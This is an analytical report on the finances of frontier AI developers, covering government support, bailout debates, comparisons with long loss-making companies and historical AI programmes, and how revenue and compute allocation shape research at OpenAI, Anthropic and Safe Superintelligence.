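State money covers much more of a developer's losses when the developer costs less to run. Funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested 1.8 billion yuan in Zhipu in March 2025, about as much as the company's adjusted loss for the first half of that year. France owns shares in Mistral and is also a customer through its armed forces.

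The US government's purchases are small compared with the developers' other sales. The defence contracts are worth at most $200 million each, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. The government can also stop buying at short notice. In February 2026 President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 144% in the next quarter.

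### The "backstop" dispute

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped to finance its data centres with the help of banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" (Newsio, 2025).

Suppose a company wants to borrow $50 billion to buy chips, and lenders ask for 9% interest because they doubt it will repay. With a government guarantee, they might accept 5%, which would save the company $2 billion a year. The government pays nothing at first, but if the company defaults and its chips sell for only $20 billion, taxpayers owe the lenders the other $30 billion. If the chance of that is one in ten, the guarantee's expected cost is $3 billion.

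Friar quickly retreated, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, adding, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" (CIOL, 2025). He made an exception for loan guarantees to American chip factories, which OpenAI had discussed, and suggested that governments could build and own computing capacity.

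David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout. He wrote that the United States had at least five major developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Other officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

But OpenAI had already asked for another form of public help. Nine days before Friar spoke, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The credit is worth 35% of qualifying investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Lehane put the investment in OpenAI's Stargate data centres at more than $400 billion over three years. If all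 of that qualified, the credit would be worth $140 billion, more than OpenAI raised in its record funding round. Much of it would go to the companies that own the buildings and chips, and OpenAI would benefit from that share only if they charged it less.

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that OpenAI had also asked for guarantees that could support its data centres. That overstates Lehane's request, which was for grants, loans and guarantees to manufacturers of supplies such as transformers and copper. But Warren also quoted an earlier OpenAI letter, from March 2025, that asked for "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles". This was for companies building AI infrastructure, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The White House never answered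 her questions about rescue plans.

### Public stakes and indirect help

By early December 2026, the US government had announced no guarantee for an AI developer's data-centre debt. But Nvidia had discussed guaranteeing $250 billion of such debt for OpenAI, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026).

The US government has shown more interest in owning shares. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In July Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a national fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $43 billion at its March valuation, but the company would have received no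 cash because it would reportedly have donated the shares (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*).

In an interview published in October, Trump ruled out nationalising the developers but said he "might" buy stakes in them. His model was the chipmaker Intel, in which the government took a stake of about 10% in 2025. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic and the administration denied discussing one. The government paid Intel $8.9 billion for its shares, mostly from grants Intel had already won. That amount would cover less than three months of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2027. A donated stake could still help OpenAI later, because a government that owned $43 billion of its shares would lose their value if the company failed.

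Governments have also lowered the cost of the industry's power and borrowing. In November 2025 the US Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor whose electricity Microsoft will buy. In February 2026 the American and Japanese governments announced a $33 billion gas power project in Ohio, under a trade deal that Japanese state lenders help finance. In summer 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from rules on how banks package and sell it.

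Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call such measures a covert bailout. They are referring to a bill that the Senate passed in November to speed up energy projects and data centres, though they acknowledge that it contains no explicit rescue. "Bailout" is too strong a word for rules that also help healthy companies. Faster permits and easier lending can lower a developer's future costs, but they don't provide cash for its immediate expenses.

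A public rescue could also help a developer's lenders without helping the developer. Dayen (2026) points out in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that private equity firms own both AI debt and life insurers. If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, generally up to a limit. These payments would protect people's pensions and some of the insurer's reputation for safety, but a developer that had defaulted would get nothing.

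### How long states paid for AI research before

Three governments have paid for AI research that earned almost nothing. One of them, Britain, funded it through ordinary research grants and had no separate national AI budget.

| Programme | Duration | Public money | Why it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British university research | About a decade, to 1973 | Research council grants | A critical official review |
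| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1982–1992 | Over ¥50 billion (about $400 million) | Its planned term ended without commercial success |
| US Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | It missed its goals, and the money moved to other computing |

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. In his 1973 report he argued that AI had fallen far short of its promises, partly because of combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at each step faces 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and 10 billion after ten, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. The council then cut most of its support, and only a few universities kept substantial groups. Large-scale funding returned ten years later, when ministers responded to competition from Japan with the Alvey programme, which had £350 million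 from government and industry.

Japan's trade ministry wanted computers that could reason with logic and understand ordinary language. It funded the work for ten years, as planned, and its researchers built working machines with hundreds of processors. By then ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted specialised ones. The ministry gave the software away and ended its funding after a short follow-up project.

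The American programme, run by the defence research agency DARPA, promised a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders. Progress was slow. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut AI research sharply because he doubted that its methods would scale. The agency kept funding computing but put more and more of the money into high-performance computers.

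None of these programmes had to earn revenue, and two of them lasted a decade, longer than most of today's developers have existed, though officials reduced or ended support when the technology disappointed them. Today's models already have paying customers and military users, so a government has less reason to doubt that they work. But the older programmes were also very cheap. Adjusted for inflation, the Strategic Computing Initiative's entire budget would cover about 11 days of OpenAI's current costs.

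### Reasons to expect a rescue

Governments have rescued companies they considered important to defence. In 1971 Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to Lockheed, a weapons maker in financial trouble because of a civil airliner. The Senate passed the measure by one vote. Lockheed repaid its lenders, and the government made a profit on the fees it charged for the guarantee.

Rivalry with China adds to the pressure. Lehane warned the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, and argued that the gap threatened America's lead in AI. An administration that thinks of AI as a race would be reluctant to let a leading developer close. But it needs the developer's models, researchers and compute, and it could keep those in the country under a different owner.

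OpenAI also cites jobs and growth. According to Lehane, the company estimated in its own analysis that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic output over three years. Most of the jobs would be in construction and manufacturing. Developers themselves employ few people. Anthropic had 5,300 staff in autumn 2026, while General Motors had about 90,000 in the United States when the Treasury rescued it in 2009. A government worried about jobs would have more reason to help suppliers and builders than developers.

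### Reasons to doubt it

Sacks's point about rival developers is the strongest objection if one company fails alone. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, likewise sees no parallel with the banks, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. A bank's collapse can freeze payments overnight, whereas many of OpenAI's customers could switch to Claude or Gemini. The argument is weaker in a general slump, when several developers and their lenders might be in trouble at once. Even then, Google would probably keep training models because it has other income.

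Public opinion is a further obstacle. In October 2026, thirteen House Democrats introduced a resolution against an AI bailout. *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives that Congress must refuse* (Casar, 2026) opposes emergency loans, debt guarantees and share purchases, both for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms exposed to them. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026) urged Republicans to take the same position. Days later Democrats won the House, according to *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026). They will be able to block new spending on a rescue once the new Congress meets in January 2027.

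Luckey (2026) explains in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that the resolution would not be binding. Politicians can also change their minds in a panic. In September 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue, then passed it four days later after share prices had plunged.

The Federal Reserve can no longer make an emergency loan to a single failing company, as it did to the insurer AIG in 2008. Since 2010, the law has allowed such loans only through programmes open to many borrowers, and not to insolvent ones. The Federal Reserve could support the market for data-centre debt, but a large rescue of OpenAI alone would probably need a vote in Congress.

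### Bankruptcy and a buyer

The resolution's sponsors want failed developers to go through ordinary bankruptcy, which could damage research less than one might expect. Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, a company can keep operating while it restructures its debts, and it can drop contracts it no longer wants. The other parties to those contracts then have to seek compensation alongside the company's other creditors. A buyer could take OpenAI's models and staff and leave behind much of its $730 billion of compute contracts.

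A buyer for OpenAI would have to move fast, because researchers whose shares had become worthless could leave for a rival within days. Few companies could afford the purchase, and most of those already make competing models, so competition authorities might object. Oracle and other suppliers would lose a large customer, so they and their lenders would have as much reason as OpenAI to ask for public money.

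A government can also fund a company through bankruptcy. In 2009 the US Treasury lent General Motors about $30 billion to operate during Chapter 11 and took 61% of the new company, while the old shareholders lost almost everything. A loan of that size would cover nine months of OpenAI's expected 2027 cash burn, or longer if the company dropped its most expensive contracts in bankruptcy.

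## What do other industries show about long losses and research on a tight budget?

Investors have often funded companies through many years of losses, but rarely through losses as large as OpenAI's. The table shows seven companies outside AI. For the five that reached a profit, it gives their total net losses up to that point. For the two that went bankrupt, it gives what Iridium spent on its satellite network and what Global Crossing owed. The amounts come from company accounts and press reports, converted to 2025 dollars.

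| Company | Business | Period of losses | Approximate amount, $ billion | What ended the losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Online shopping | 1994–2002 | 5.6 | Cost cuts after the dot-com crash |
| Tesla | Electric cars | 2003–2019 | 9 | A cheaper car, and sales of emissions credits |
| Uber | Ride-hailing | 2009–2022 | 40 | Cost cuts, and more travel after the pandemic |
| Regeneron | Drugs | 1988–2011 | 2 | An eye drug |
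| Moderna | Vaccines | 2010–2020 | 2.9 | A Covid-19 vaccine |
| Iridium | Satellite phones | 1991–1999 | 10 | Bankruptcy |
| Global Crossing | Fibre-optic cables | 1997–2002 | 22 | Bankruptcy |

Uber is the usual comparison for OpenAI. Sevilla and colleagues put its accumulated deficit at $32.5 billion over 14 years of losses, or about $40 billion after inflation. But Uber made a profit in one of those years, 2018, its last as a private company. Its next profitable year was 2023, and large investment gains helped both times, according to AP News' *In a first for Uber since becoming a public company* (2024). Uber's losses also overstate how much cash it needed. Of the $9.1 billion it lost in 2022, about $7 billion came from outside its operations, according to figures in Finboard's *Uber Technologies, Inc*, mainly because its stakes in other companies fell in value. Fortune (2018) reported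 that investors had put $17.3 billion into Uber by March 2018.

OpenAI reached this scale much faster. Its operating losses for 2024 and 2025 total almost $30 billion, and at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 it would lose $40 billion in about nine months. Its losses are also larger relative to its sales. OpenAI's operating loss in that quarter was about $1.35 per dollar of revenue, compared with a little over 60 cents for Uber in 2019 and about 31 cents for Amazon in 2000. Anthropic's was less than 4 cents over the first nine months of 2026.

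Amazon survived partly through good timing. It sold about $680 million of bonds in February 2000, weeks before technology shares began to collapse, and cut 1,300 jobs the following year. Uber cut research as well as jobs. In 2020 it handed its self-driving car unit to a start-up, Aurora, along with a $400 million investment. Five years later Uber reported $10 billion of free cash flow and expected to become the world's largest provider of self-driving trips, mostly in cars that other companies develop. Uber could give up that research because its main advantage was its network of riders and drivers. A frontier AI developer is less free to give up research, because its customers pay for the results.

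Regeneron and Moderna show that investors can fund research for a decade or two without a product. Regulators approved Regeneron's first drug 20 years after the company was founded. But both companies were cheap to run by AI standards, and Regeneron's total losses over 24 years equal about two weeks of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026. Moderna also still needed cash after it became profitable. When demand for its Covid-19 vaccine fell, it lost $4.7 billion in 2023, more than in its first 11 years combined.

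Iridium had to put a whole network of satellites into orbit before it could sell reliable phone calls around the world. It started service in November 1998 and went bankrupt nine months later, because few people wanted an expensive, heavy phone that worked poorly indoors. Global Crossing borrowed to lay cables across oceans and continents while its rivals did the same, and prices collapsed. In both cases, investors had spent most of the money before they learned how much customers would pay.

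These seven companies are famous because they succeeded or failed on a large scale, so they don't show how often companies that lose money for years survive.

### Funding in stages

Investors rarely give a young company all the money it will need up front. They usually pay for it to reach the next milestone, such as a prototype or a clinical trial, and then decide whether to invest more.

Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a one-in-four chance of returning $32 billion. The average return is $8 billion, so investors who pay for everything at the start lose $2 billion on average. But if a first stage costing $2 billion shows whether the idea works, investors can stop when it doesn't, and they spend the other $8 billion only one time in four. Their average spending falls to $4 billion, so they gain $4 billion on average.

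Early investors risk finding that nobody will fund the next stage, as strategy+business' *The Impact of Financing Risk on Innovative Startups* describes. If a successful first stage has only an even chance of attracting more money, the project's average gain falls from $4 billion to $1 billion. Below a one-in-three chance, the first stage is no longer worth funding, though the technology is just as promising. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, the economists Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) model this risk and find that it most harms the most innovative ventures, where the right to stop funding is worth most. Investors can protect such a company by giving it more money at the start, but they then lose some of that right. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that extremely novel technologies may need a boom to get through their early years.

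A company that depends on many rounds can fail even if each one is likely to succeed. If each of six rounds has a 90% chance of closing, the chance that all six close is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.53

If the company could raise the same money in three larger rounds, with the same odds in each, its chance would be 73%. That gives a developer a reason to raise more than it needs while investors are willing.

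### Hot and cold markets

The 53% figure is correct only if each round's success is independent of the others, but in practice they all depend on the mood of the same investors. If the market is good 80% of the time, when a round has a 98% chance of closing, and bad 20% of the time, when the chance is 58%, the average chance is still 90%. But if the same market lasts through all six rounds, a developer's chance of closing them all rises to 72%.

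However, the developers are now more likely to fail together. In this example, four developers have a 17% chance of all missing at least one funding round, compared with less than 1% if each had the same 72% chance of raising every round but their outcomes were independent. Real markets change over several years, so the true effect is probably smaller.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004 to measure how much market conditions at the first round matter. Start-ups funded in a busy quarter had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for those funded in a quiet one. But among companies that reached an IPO, those from busy quarters were worth about $54 million more on the day. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.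 Investors seem to have backed riskier ideas in booms rather than simply becoming careless, which should have made the successes smaller too. The pattern held when comparing the same investors' choices in busy and quiet times.

A boom might also happen because there are more promising ideas to fund. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at money raised one to two years earlier by buyout funds, which purchase established companies. Pension funds and universities often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so money for buyouts and for start-ups tends to rise together. When venture capital grew for this reason, investors still moved towards riskier start-ups. The test assumes that buyout fundraising doesn't predict how risky new inventions will be two years later. If the pattern holds for AI, many of the laboratories that raised money in 2026 will fail,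 and a few will be worth far more than laboratories founded in a quieter year.

### Funders who cannot stop

Some funders keep paying for a project that has disappointed them. In *Credit and Efficiency* (1995), the economists Dewatripont and Maskin offered an explanation that does not depend on politics or poor judgement. Suppose a bank puts $1 billion into a project that turns out to be slow and needs another $1 billion to return $1.5 billion. The bank would have refused the project at the start, because it loses $500 million overall. But the first billion is already spent, and the second would earn a profit of $500 million, so the bank pays. Managers who expect this have less reason to avoid poor projects. Dewatripont and Maskin regard such leniency as normal and ask what could prevent it.

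Dewatripont and Maskin suggest dividing the funding among many lenders. If the first lender cannot afford the second payment, it must bring in another, which will take part of the return. The first lender then has less reason to supervise the project closely, so the project is likely to earn less and the second payment may no longer be worth making. A threat to stop funding the project therefore becomes believable. They also argue that divided lenders put too much weight on quick returns.

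Alphabet resembles the single large bank. When DeepMind could not repay its £1.1 billion loan, Alphabet turned the loan into shareholder funding. A start-up with many small investors is in the opposite position. SoftBank is closer to Alphabet, because much of its $64.6 billion investment in OpenAI could lose its value if a later funding round failed, but SoftBank's own lenders could stop it from investing more.

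In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors who tolerate early failure choose less radical projects. This tolerance costs them money because they will sometimes keep funding a failing project, and the most experimental projects can't offer enough in return. An investor who is ready to stop after the first bad result can back a more experimental project.

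### IPOs without profits

Stock market investors often buy shares in companies that lose money. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) reports that 19% of the companies that went public in the United States in the 1980s had made a loss in the year before listing. The share reached 78% in 1999 and 2000, fell to 46% in the following decade and averaged 70% from 2011 to 2025. Among drug and biotechnology companies that listed between 2001 and 2025, only 4% were profitable, and the typical one had no sales.

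These investors' returns depended more on a company's sales than on its profits. The table shows average three-year returns for technology companies, measured from the closing price on the first day of trading and excluding IPOs from 1999 and 2000.

| Technology companies at IPO | Average three-year return | Compared with the market, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales above $100 million, profitable | 62% | +16 |
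| Sales above $100 million, loss-making | 41% | +11 |
| Sales below $100 million, profitable | 43% | −13 |
| Sales below $100 million, loss-making | 28% | −19 |

OpenAI would belong in the second row, which is encouraging for its plan to go public while making large losses. But the years missing from the table matter if the AI boom resembles the dot-com boom. Venture-backed technology companies that listed between 1999 and 2024, a period that includes the dot-com bubble, lost investors an average of 13% over three years.

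The sums are also far larger than the proceeds of any single IPO in Ritter's data. The 3,365 technology IPOs from 1980 to 2025 raised about $425 billion in total, not adjusted for inflation. OpenAI alone expects to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

### Research after an IPO

An IPO gives a company more money for research, but it can also make the research less ambitious. This effect is hard to measure by comparing a company before and after its IPO, because companies often list just after a breakthrough they would have struggled to repeat anyway.

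Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and then withdrew. Some might have withdrawn because their research was going badly, so he used movements in the Nasdaq share index during the two months after each filing. A fall in the index leads more companies to withdraw, but should have little to do with the quality of their research over the next five years. As a check, he found that index movements at other times had no effect on later research.

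Bernstein's study covered nearly 2,000 companies and 40,000 patents, according to Andrews (2013). He scored each patent by dividing the number of later patents that cited it by the average for the same year and field. Going public reduced this score by about 40% over five years, while the number of patents stayed the same. Inventors became about 18% more likely to leave, and the patents of those who stayed fell in quality by 48%. The companies made up for part of this by buying other firms, whose patents came to almost a third of their total. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since Bernstein's 2011 draft put the 40% decline at 50%.

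A shortage of cash cannot explain these results, because the companies that went public had better access to money than those that withdrew. Newly rich inventors had less reason to stay, and managers may have preferred safe projects that were easy to explain to shareholders. Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from investors, which supports the explanation about managers. Shares with extra votes, which Ritter finds at 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, might give founders similar protection.

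A newer study in the *Journal of Marketing* examined 207 makers of consumer goods that went public over thirty years. Carrier Management (2022) reports that about 70% of the IPOs led to a slump in innovation, but that companies avoided it if they had built the skills and product plans for breakthroughs before listing. This suggests that the slump also occurs outside technology, though household products are very different from frontier models.

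The effect on the whole economy may be better than the effect on each company. *IPOs and Innovation* (Bernstein, 2012) points out that inventors who leave can start new companies, and that the hope of an IPO may encourage people to found companies. Patent citations are also a weak measure of AI research, because developers keep many of their best methods secret and publish others without patenting them.

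### Research when money is short

Young companies' research depends heavily on what they earn and what investors will give them. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing innovation and growth*, estimated how research spending at American high-technology firms responded to cash flow and to money from new shares during the research boom of the 1990s. Both had a significant effect at young firms but not at mature ones. The effect was large enough that changes in available funding could explain most of the boom. This suggests that good research does not always find funding.

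Loans are a poor substitute for selling shares to fund research. In a comparison across countries, Brown, Martinsson and Petersen found that better access to stock market funding was associated with more research, while better credit markets were not. A lender can seize a factory if the borrower defaults, but can recover little from a failed experiment. Loans against data centres and chips help AI developers get compute, but don't help them pay researchers.

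Recessions hurt the newest start-ups most. Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, matched venture capital deals to 2.7 million American patents from 1976 to 2017. The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, while the number of late-stage deals hardly changed. In normal times, about 3% of early-stage companies' patents were among the most-cited 1% of all patents, compared with about 2% in recessions. Late-stage companies' patents showed no such decline.

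Howell and colleagues found no sign that individual companies became less inventive. The decline seems to come mainly from investors choosing safer start-ups. Investors also spent a larger share of their money on companies they had already backed. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession kept up the quality of their patents, which again suggests that funding mattered more than a lack of ideas.

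OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the late-stage companies in the study, so an ordinary recession might do more harm to new laboratories than to them. But they need far more money than those companies did, and a slump in AI itself would be harder to survive. Howell and colleagues cite a 2015 study by co-author Richard Townsend, which found that after the dot-com crash, venture capital firms that had invested heavily in information technology became more likely to stop funding their other companies, including biotechnology firms. If OpenAI's backers took large losses, they might likewise have less to invest in developers that were doing well.

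### What is different about AI

Frontier AI developers need so much money that a few investors have to supply most of it. Hundreds of venture capital firms can put $50 million into a biotechnology start-up, but hardly anyone can invest $30 billion. A frontier developer that loses one backer may not find another as large, but its backers also have more to lose if they stop funding it.

AI models also become outdated much faster than most products that took years of losses to create. Patents usually protect a new drug for about a decade after it reaches the market. After Iridium went bankrupt, investors bought its satellite network for about $25 million and kept its first satellites serving customers for nearly twenty years. GPT-5 led its rivals for about three months. Whoever bought a failed AI developer could use its chips for several years, but its models would soon fall behind.

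Frequent releases do help investors, because a developer finds out within months whether customers want its latest model, while Iridium's backers had to wait until the satellites were in orbit. AI research is therefore well suited to funding in stages, although long compute contracts remove part of this advantage.

Amazon lost money in its early years while building warehouses and a base of regular customers, and Uber lost money building a network that new rivals found expensive to copy. A leading AI developer also gains customers, experienced researchers and data on how people use its models. But business customers can use several companies' models side by side, and researchers can take much of what they know to a rival. If those advantages prove weak, an AI developer will have to keep spending heavily on research after it becomes profitable, as drug companies do, but with much less time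 to earn the money back.

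## Does the need for revenue slow a leading developer's research?

Customers slow a developer's research in some ways and speed it up in others. Serving them uses compute that researchers could have used, and engineers and managers spend time winning and keeping them. But customers also pay for more compute and more researchers, and growing sales persuade investors to fund even more.

### A hundred units of compute

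Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 40 to serve customers, leaving 60 for research. If it stopped selling, its researchers would have all 100 units immediately. But if continued sales let it triple its compute to 300 units next year, and research kept its 60% share, researchers would then have 180. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Choice | Research this year | All compute next year | Research next year |
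| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop selling, and compute stays the same | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep selling, compute triples, and 40% serves customers | 60 | 300 | 180 |
| Keep selling, compute triples, and 70% serves customers | 60 | 300 | 90 |
| Keep selling, compute grows by half, and 40% serves customers | 60 | 150 | 90 |
| Stop selling, and investors double the compute anyway | 100 | 200 | 200 |

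If a developer gives 60% of its compute to research, sales must raise its total compute by at least two-thirds, or its researchers will have less than they could have had without sales. In the second row, they fall 40 units behind in the first year and make that up halfway through the second.

Developers can't buy a large amount of extra compute within a few weeks, so at first, serving more customers only takes compute away from research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company moved compute from research to keep ChatGPT's new image generator running when it became a craze in March 2025.

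The benefit also depends on how much revenue is left after costs other than research. Excluding research costs, OpenAI lost $1.7 billion in 2025, so its revenue paid for none of its research directly. Sales helped research only because they led investors to expect a bigger business.

### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for serving its models in 2025, according to audited accounts that Zitron obtained. Epoch AI has made similar breakdowns for three other developers from press reports and listing documents. The 2024 figure for OpenAI is an older Epoch AI estimate.

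| Developer and period | Research compute, $ billion | Serving compute, $ billion | Research share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 5 | about 2 | about 70% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (Microsoft only) | 10.59 | 6.05 | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.142 | 0.038 | 79% |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | 0.183 | 0.009 | 95% |

The two Chinese developers devoted a larger share of their compute to research because they had few customers. Zhipu devoted 95% and OpenAI 64%, but Zhipu's research compute was less than a fiftieth of OpenAI's, though the Zhipu figure covers only half a year. OpenAI's research share seems to have fallen slightly between 2024 and 2025, while the amount going to research doubled.

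Anthropic's prospectus allows a later comparison. *Anthropic’s S-1, Part 2* (Parekh, 2026) gives the company's costs per $100 of revenue, which the table converts into dollars.

| $ billion | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1.2 | 16.3 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| Left over for research | −0.3 | 9.2 |
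| Research and development | 1.8 | 9.8 |

Anthropic's customers paid for none of its research in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, they paid for more than 90% of a research budget five times as large. Investors had shown that they would fund a good deal of research without profits. But customers' contribution grew by about $9.5 billion between those two half-years, which is more than Safe Superintelligence is known to have raised from all its investors before Nvidia's reported $5 billion investment.

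Spending on compute alone followed much the same pattern. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending rose from $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion between the two half-years, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At most 44% of it went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27% in 2026. The rest, which went to research and free users, grew fivefold, from $1.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

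Anthropic counts compute for free users as a marketing cost, so research did not get all of the remaining compute. Sales and marketing cost about $3.7 billion in the first half of 2026, a good part of which was commission to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Even if the full amount had gone to compute for free users, research would still have had $2.8 billion of compute, twice the most it could have had a year earlier.

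Anthropic could give customers a smaller share of its compute because its revenue grew much faster than its compute costs. *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026) reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while compute costs were four times as high. The gap narrowed in the third quarter. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts third-quarter compute spending at nearly $10 billion, or 59 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents. Anthropic had spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023.

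None of these accounts separates the search for new ideas from ordinary engineering. Companies normally book the work of building and improving products as research and development, so a developer could drop every long-range project without reducing its reported R&D spending. Anthropic has started to publish more detail. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly disclose how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

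### Sutskever's case for having no products

Ilya Sutskever, the founder of Safe Superintelligence, defended his company's lack of products on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He argued that its larger rivals had less of a research advantage than their funding suggested. He said that much of their money went to serving customers, that they needed many engineers and salespeople, and that their researchers had to spread their compute over many kinds of model and product feature. He thought this left them with not much more for any one new idea than his own company had.

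He added that new ideas rarely need the largest computers at first. In 2012 his team trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the neural network boom, on two graphics chips. Google's researchers developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, on a few dozen chips at most. A company without products could also ignore what he called the rat race of the market.

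Shares of compute support his point only to a limited extent. If OpenAI had put all the compute it bought from Microsoft for research and serving in 2025 toward research, its researchers would have had 57% more.

The comparison is unfavorable to him when judged by totals. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion when he spoke, by the lower of the available counts. If it had spent all of that on research compute in a single year, it would have bought 28% of what OpenAI's researchers got from Microsoft that year. OpenAI once had almost nothing to sell, and in 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, according to its tax filing. Its research compute in 2025 cost more than a thousand times as much, and investors would hardly have paid for that without ChatGPT.

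His argument about spreading compute too thinly is stronger. If OpenAI had divided its $10.59 billion equally among ten lines of research, each would have had about $1 billion a year, and Safe Superintelligence could have matched one of them for three years. Safe Superintelligence may also have more compute per researcher than OpenAI. If it rented 50 megawatts for 33 people, each would have about $19 million of compute a year. OpenAI's research compute came to $3 million for each of its roughly 3,500 employees in late 2025, or $9 million for each researcher if a third of them did research.

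A company without sales can therefore test one unusual idea properly. If the idea worked and then needed a computer as large as OpenAI's, the company would have trouble unless investors paid for that too. Sutskever told the podcast that he might release products earlier if superintelligence took a long time, and that he saw value in letting people experience powerful AI before it was fully developed.

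### The code red

On 1 December 2025 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was in a "code red" over ChatGPT, according to The Information and the Wall Street Journal. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier and was gaining users. Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and better suited to each user. He moved people between teams and set up a daily call for those in charge.

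To make room, OpenAI postponed advertising, shopping and health agents, and work on Pulse, which prepares a personal daily briefing. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would also pause side projects such as Sora, its video generator, for eight weeks. The delays that can be measured from later launches were short. OpenAI introduced a health service in early January and began testing advertisements on 9 February, ten weeks after the memo.

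Nearly everything on that list was a product, and one item, advertising, was a new source of income. A company desperate for cash would have hurried its advertising, so competition for users explains the code red better than a shortage of money. The two are connected, though, because OpenAI's valuation depended on ChatGPT keeping its lead. The code red also sped up one kind of research, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

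OpenAI's decision to close Sora looks more like a direct choice about compute. It announced in March 2026, about six months after launching the app, that it would close it to focus on coding tools and business customers. Sevilla and colleagues had cited a claim that people were making almost seven million videos a day in November 2025. They estimated that the videos had cost OpenAI roughly $250 million by mid-December, about 6% of what it spent on serving all its models in the four months after GPT-5's release. The app brought in very little revenue. OpenAI said that Sora's researchers would continue to study how models can simulate the physical world, for use in robotics. Money and competition both played a part in the closure, because a popular free app was using chips that could have served paying programmers, whom Anthropic was winning over.

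### Researchers who left over priorities

Several senior researchers have said that OpenAI left too little room for their work. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on its reasoning models, resigned in January 2026 to "explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". The Financial Times reported the next month that he had asked for more compute and staff to study continual learning, in which models keep learning after training ends. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, thought the existing approach to language models was more promising. Other employees told the newspaper that researchers had to apply to senior managers for compute, and that projects outside language models often got too little or none.

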